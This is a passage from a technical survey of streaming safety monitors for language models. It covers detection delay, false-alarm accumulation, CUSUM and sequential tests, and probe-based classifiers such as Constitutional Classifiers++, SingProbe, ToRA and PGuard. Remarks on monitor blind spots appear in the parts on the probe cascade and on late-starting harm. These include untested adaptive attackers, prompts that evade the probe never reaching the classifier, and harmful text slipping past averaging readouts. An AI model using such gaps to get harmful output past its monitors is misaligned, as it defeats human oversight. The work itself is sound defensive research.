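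Shuffling is a more direct test. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) detects failing answers from sudden changes in a model's output probabilities. Because shuffling can't change a maximum, the paper's shuffled controls mainly test averages over windows and the timing of the peak. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) shuffled the states of whole sentences within each chain of thought. In the original order, a model that switches between several transition rules predicted the next state better than a single linear rule, but after shuffling it did worse. The states of a reasoning trace therefore have temporal structure, but this experiment doesn't show that the structure separates good outputs from bad ones.

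The result of a shuffling test on the trajectories of Chrabąszcz and colleagues depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling the scores $p_1,\dots,p_T$ leaves their mean, maximum and variance unchanged but moves the final score to a random position. That score is among the most influential features for harmful responses, so the forest would probably do worse for a reason that has little to do with dynamics.

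Even a forest restricted to the mean, maximum and variance would be partly sensitive to order. Reordering the scores in a trajectory doesn't change their mean, but reordering the hidden states can, because a high value that arrives early stays in the running maximum for longer. In the example with two tokens, the mean score is 0.5 in one order and −2 in the other.

Shuffling the hidden states before taking the running maxima avoids both problems. Shuffling the prompt and the reasoning separately preserves the last score of each part and the length of the text, and changes only the path between these points. The forest would also have to train on shuffled trajectories, since otherwise it might fail only because they are unfamiliar. On Aegis, the forest trained on WildGuardMix averages 81.6%, compared with 72.5% for static scores with the better sign. If it still reached about 81% after shuffling,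 the order of the states would explain almost none of the difference.

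## Scoring an output while it is being written

Many trajectory features, such as the mean score in the last third of a text, require the complete text. But chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a score computed at the end comes after the user has read the harmful part. To stop a harmful answer in time, a monitor has to score each prefix, meaning the text written so far. It must react soon after the harmful part begins, even if a long harmless passage came before. It also scores the answer again at every token, so a 2,000-token answer creates 2,000 chances for a false alarm.

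### Detection delay

The detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the harmful part and the alarm. Suppose an answer's token scores are 0 for the first 1,000 tokens and 1 from then on, and the monitor raises an alarm at 0.5. After $k$ harmful tokens the running mean is $k/(1000+k)$, which reaches 0.5 only at token 2,000. The mean over a 16-token window reaches 0.5 after eight harmful tokens. An exponential moving average with weight $\alpha$ equals $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, so with $\alpha=0.5$ it reaches the threshold at the first harmful token.

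| Readout | Delay in tokens | Independent tokens whose average is equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean | 1,000 | 1,000 or more |
| 16-token window | 8 | 16 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.1$ | 7 | 19 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum of token scores | 1 | 1 |

He and colleagues combine two of these when they run their probes, applying a moving average with weight 0.1 to the means of 16-token windows. In the example, the combination takes 16 tokens.

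With a lower threshold, the running mean would detect harmful text sooner. At 0.1 it would take 112 harmful tokens, but detection could also be triggered by noise near the start of an answer, when the mean covers only a few tokens.

The best memory length depends on how strong the evidence is. If the readout's noise is normally distributed, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per token requires a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations of that noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the moving average with $\alpha=0.5$ needs a threshold of 0.74 and reaches it after two harmful tokens. If their standard deviation is 1, it needs a threshold of 2.5, which the jump from 0 to 1 would rarely produce. With that much noise, a 25-token window needs a threshold of 0.85 and reaches it after 22 harmful tokens.

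### False alarms add up

A rate of 1 in 100,000 per token sounds low. Over 2,000 independent tokens, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{2000}\approx 2\%.$$

If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, as in the earlier example, that means about 200 false alarms for every unsafe output. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.05% per output would require a rate of about 1 in 4 million per token.

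Two neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens, so their false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer outputs than they would if the scores were independent. The chance of a false alarm in an output can't exceed the sum of the chances per token, which is also 2% here. A developer can avoid this calculation by taking the highest score in each of many safe outputs and setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of those maxima exceed it. This accounts for dependence, but the threshold will be too low for outputs much longer than those used to set it.

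Another option is to require more evidence before stopping. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops generation once its monitor has classified $k$ tokens as harmful, whether or not they are adjacent. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 token in 1,000, independently, a harmless 2,000-token answer gets two wrong flags on average. Raising $k$ from 1 to 5 reduces the chance of stopping that answer from 86% to 5%. But the count never goes down, so a long enough harmless answer will reach any $k$.

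Monitors can also check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) scores the text at the end of each sentence while the language model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed the check. With 20-token sentences, a 2,000-token output requires 100 decisions instead of 2,000. If the monitor detects harmful text late in a sentence, the user still doesn't see it, although all text appears slightly later.

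### Sequential tests

Statisticians have studied such decisions since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of token scores in harmless and harmful text. Each token contributes evidence $Z_t=\log\big(p_1(s_t)/p_0(s_t)\big)$, and the test adds this up until the sum crosses one of two limits:

$$\sum_t Z_t\ge\log\frac{1-b}{a}\;\;\text{(harmful)},\qquad \sum_t Z_t\le\log\frac{b}{1-a}\;\;\text{(harmless)},$$

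where $a$ and $b$ are the accepted rates of false alarms and misses. For normal scores with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 1, the evidence is $Z_t=s_t-\tfrac12$, which averages −0.5 in harmless text and +0.5 in harmful text. With both error rates at 1%, the limits are ±4.6, and the test takes about nine tokens.

Wald's test assumes that the whole text is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful. In the example with 1,000 harmless tokens, it would declare the answer harmless after about nine tokens and stop checking. If it kept adding, the sum would be about −500 when the harmful part began and would take another 1,000 tokens to return to zero. The running mean has the same delay because its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero.

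E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+Z_t).$$

For the scores 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, the evidence is −0.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.1, and $S_t$ takes the values 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. A threshold of $\ln 100{,}000\approx11.5$ gives an average of at least 100,000 harmless tokens between false alarms. Harmful text adds 0.5 per token, so detection takes about 23 tokens, however much harmless text came before it.

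*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the step at which a reasoning model becomes confident. In its equivalent formula, $S_t$ is the highest sum of evidence over all stretches that end at token $t$, or zero if all those sums are negative. CUSUM therefore scans windows of every length, like the scan statistics for hidden passages, but stores only one number. It also locates the change, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the last reset to estimate where an attacker's added text begins in a prompt.

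For large $\gamma$, no rule with an average of $\gamma$ tokens between false alarms can have a worst-case average delay much below $\ln\gamma/D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $Z_t$ after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit if the tokens are independent and both distributions are known, but real hidden states meet neither condition.

A related method allows for dependence between tokens. It multiplies together factors whose expected value, given everything so far, is at most 1 as long as nothing is wrong. The chance that the product ever exceeds 50 is then at most 2%, however often the monitor checks it. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a test to detect when a model gets stuck in repetition. But its deployed version resets like CUSUM, which removes the guarantee, so its false alarm rate has to be measured.

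### How far real detectors are from the limit

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to the RAGTruth answers and the 33 features of the earlier recurrent detector. All the classifiers in the paper use only the text written so far, and their thresholds allow an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

| Detector | Mean delay when it detects | Onsets detected |
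|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, shuffled training, with CUSUM | 15.6 tokens | 21% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The theoretical minimum is $\ln 100/3.5\approx1.3$ tokens, where 3.5 is a rough estimate of $D$. Hallucinated spans last about 11 tokens on average, so even the fastest detector typically raises its alarm just before the span ends.

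Most of the improvement over logistic regression comes from better scores for single tokens. Adding CUSUM to the boosted trees cut their delay from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens, while the recurrent network's further gain was within the noise. The delays are also measured over different sets of onsets. The recurrent network detects fewer onsets than the trees do, and if the ones it detects are easier, its speed advantage is partly a selection effect.

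A budget of one false alarm per 100 tokens is far too loose for practical use. An average answer has about 120 tokens, so if alarms were independent, about 70% of clean answers would trigger one. The loose budget also makes logistic regression, the linear detector, hard to distinguish from chance. Itkin's delays with misses included imply that roughly 70 tokens remained after a missed onset. Random alarms at the budgeted rate would go off within 70 tokens half the time, after 31 tokens on average, which is almost exactly logistic regression's delay. The other detectors clearly react faster.

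### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Separate classifiers for streamed text require a lot of computation. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers* increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's own hidden states could replace a separate classifier. Its experiments classified prompts, not outputs, and the training data was about 70,000 synthetic prompts, some seeking help with biological weapons and the rest harmless.

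Cunningham and colleagues tested a mean probe, the moving-average probe described earlier (applied to probabilities instead of raw scores), and a suffix probe, which reads the final state after an added question asking whether the text is harmful. They compared all three with separate classifiers of different sizes, mainly at low false positive rates.

The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6% of the main model's computation. The other two probes performed between classifiers that need 2% and 9%. The mean and moving-average probes share weights, so their results differ only because they combine the token scores differently. Cunningham and colleagues had to regularise these weights 100 times more strongly than those of the last-token probes, because scores for single tokens vary much more than averages do.

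A probe can also decide which texts a larger classifier should check. If the probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model and sends 5% of harmless texts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is $0.1\%+0.05\times100\%=5.1\%$. In the experiments, using the moving-average probe this way reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Cunningham and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the probes, and a prompt that evades the probe never reaches the larger classifier.

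### Training a probe on prefixes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* extended these probes to outputs in January 2026. Its classifiers score each token in the context of the whole exchange so far, because an answer that calls a chemical a "food flavoring" may look harmless without the question. The training data have only one label $y$ per exchange, so prefixes have no labels of their own. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later becomes harmful. A probe trained on every token with ordinary log loss will score the shared text at 0.5. This score correctly forecasts the final label, but it is useless for judging whether the text so far is harmful.

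The training rule first averages scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\big),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the token's hidden states from all layers. It then computes a loss at every position and gives the highest-scoring positions most of the weight:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge16}a_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u\ge16}e^{\bar z_u/\tau}},$$

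with $\ell$ the log loss and $\tau=1$. (Texts shorter than 16 tokens get a single average.)

Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions with $\bar z_t=-4$, followed by 20 with $\bar z_t=+4$. Under equal weights the loss is 3.35, nearly all of it from the harmless beginning, so training would raise the scores there. Under the weighted rule the beginning gets only 0.2% of the weight and the loss is 0.02, so the scores there can stay at −4. In a harmless exchange with 119 positions at −4 and one at +4, the weighted rule gives the single high score 96% of the weight, and the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.05 under equal weights.

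This matches deployment, where one high score at any prefix stops the answer. McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe uses similar weights, but it combines the token scores into one number and computes a single loss for the whole text. The new rule applies the loss to the prefix scores. Training still differs from deployment in one way, because the deployed probe replaces the window with a moving average to save memory.

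The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, objects that scores are arbitrary at the start of training, so the weights may amplify random peaks. Its own rule uses weights proportional to $e^{\beta p_t/T}$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability and $\beta$ grows from 0 to 1 as the predictions spread out, so training starts with nearly equal weights. But because $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than $e^{1/T}$ times another. At $T=1$ this limit is 2.7, and 1,000 harmless tokens before 50 harmful ones would get at least 88% of the weight. The rule therefore needs a temperature well below 1 to keep most of the weight off long harmless beginnings.

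### Results and refusal rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack earlier systems, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than shorter or longer ones. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The test counts an attack as blocked if the probe raises an alarm at any point, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the model wrote before the alarm.

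For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the Haiku model's score.

| System | Computation, first row = 100 | Refusals in real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
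|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without affecting the answers. The deployment covered a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of it.

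The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it, so its clear advantage is that it needs less compute. The evidence that it protects better is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but with only one event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

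### Delays in streaming monitors

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) directly compared the delays of three monitors on a small Qwen3 model. The monitors were Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is a separate guard model, SingProbe, and their own method, ToRA. ToRA runs each token through the upper half of the model a second time with small trained adapters, while sharing the model's weights and memory. They set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe responses.

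| Monitor | Unsafe responses detected, 5% / 1% | Median delay in tokens, 5% / 1% | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% / 61.0% | 7 / 17 | 85.9% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% / 48.5% | 7 / 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% / 59.5% | 5 / 8.3 | 3.5% |

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% lowers each monitor's detection rate by more than 20 points and lengthens the delays. The delays are approximate because, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out, this test set marks the first unsafe sentence rather than the first unsafe token. The median delays also cover only the responses that each monitor detected.

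ToRA's adapters change the hidden states themselves, so its lead over SingProbe doesn't come from modelling token order on top of those states. ToRA was also trained on more precise labels. For each unsafe training response, the guard model marked where the unsafe content began, and Zibakhsh and colleagues labelled sampled positions before that point as safe. SingProbe was trained on different data, with labels for whole responses.

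*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, compares probes with and without memory of earlier tokens. One version scores each token separately, another keeps moving averages at several speeds, and a third uses a recurrent network. The versions with memory detected unsafe responses better, which could be because they use the order of tokens, have more parameters or average better. Memory adds little computation. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the version without memory slowed generation by less than 1.3%, and the versions with it by less than 2.4%. *PGuard* can also update its memory at every token but report a score only every few tokens.

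Google uses probes in publicly available versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. Their published tests cover only prompts, so they don't show how quickly such probes would stop a harmful answer.

### Running updates and useful intermediate scores

As mentioned earlier, attention pooling can update its score from two running totals, without rereading earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues rewrite these totals as a moving average with a changing weight. Let $g_n=q^\top h_n$ be the attention score of token $n$, $u_n=v^\top h_n$ its contribution, and $Z_n=\sum_{j\le n}e^{g_j}$. The pooled score $A_n$ then changes by

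$$A_{n+1}=A_n+\beta_{n+1}(u_{n+1}-A_n),\qquad \beta_{n+1}=\frac{e^{g_{n+1}}}{Z_n+e^{g_{n+1}}}.$$

The exponentials can become too large for a computer (in 32-bit arithmetic, this happens at attention scores of about 89), so the program stores $\ell_n=\log Z_n$ instead. With $m=\max(\ell_n,g_{n+1})$, it computes

$$\ell_{n+1}=m+\log\big(e^{\ell_n-m}+e^{g_{n+1}-m}\big),\qquad \beta_{n+1}=e^{g_{n+1}-\ell_{n+1}}.$$

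Each set of attention weights thus needs only two stored numbers, whatever the length of the text.

The update is exact, but it doesn't remove the delay. After 1,000 harmless tokens with an attention score of 0, a harmful token with a score of 3 gets a weight of 2%. If harmless tokens contribute 0 and harmful ones 1, the pooled score reaches 0.5 after 50 harmful tokens. With an attention score of 10, the first harmful token gets 96% of the weight, so the monitor reacts at once.

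Mean, softmax and attention probes can all be updated at every token, so computing their scores doesn't require the whole exchange, contrary to what He et al. write. But an updated score is useful only if it reacts to new text and the probe's training makes it meaningful for an unfinished answer.

| Readout | Can it run token by token? | Intermediate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes, from a sum and a count | Nearly useless for harm that begins late |
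| Attention pooling | Yes, from two numbers per set of weights | Useful if harmful tokens get much larger weights |
| Maximum of token scores | Yes, from one number | React at once, but one wrong peak is permanent |
| Single position, trained on final tokens | Yes, with nothing stored | Unreliable before the end |
| Single position, trained on prefixes | Yes, with nothing stored | Useful at every token |
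| State after an added question | Only by asking again each time | Useful, but expensive |

Asking a 100-token question after every output token would make the model process 100 extra tokens for each one it writes. The two single-position rows use the same formula and differ only in training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' last-token scores changed sharply from one token to the next, whereas *PGuard*'s version without memory is trained on labelled positions throughout the text.

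As with the running maxima in the previous section, scoring an answer while it streams makes the result depend on token order, even if the readout itself ignores order. Suppose 50 tokens of an answer score 1 and the other 950 score 0. The final mean is 0.05 wherever the 50 tokens are. If they come first, the running mean starts at 1 and the monitor stops the answer immediately. If they come last, the running mean never exceeds 0.05, and the user receives all 50.
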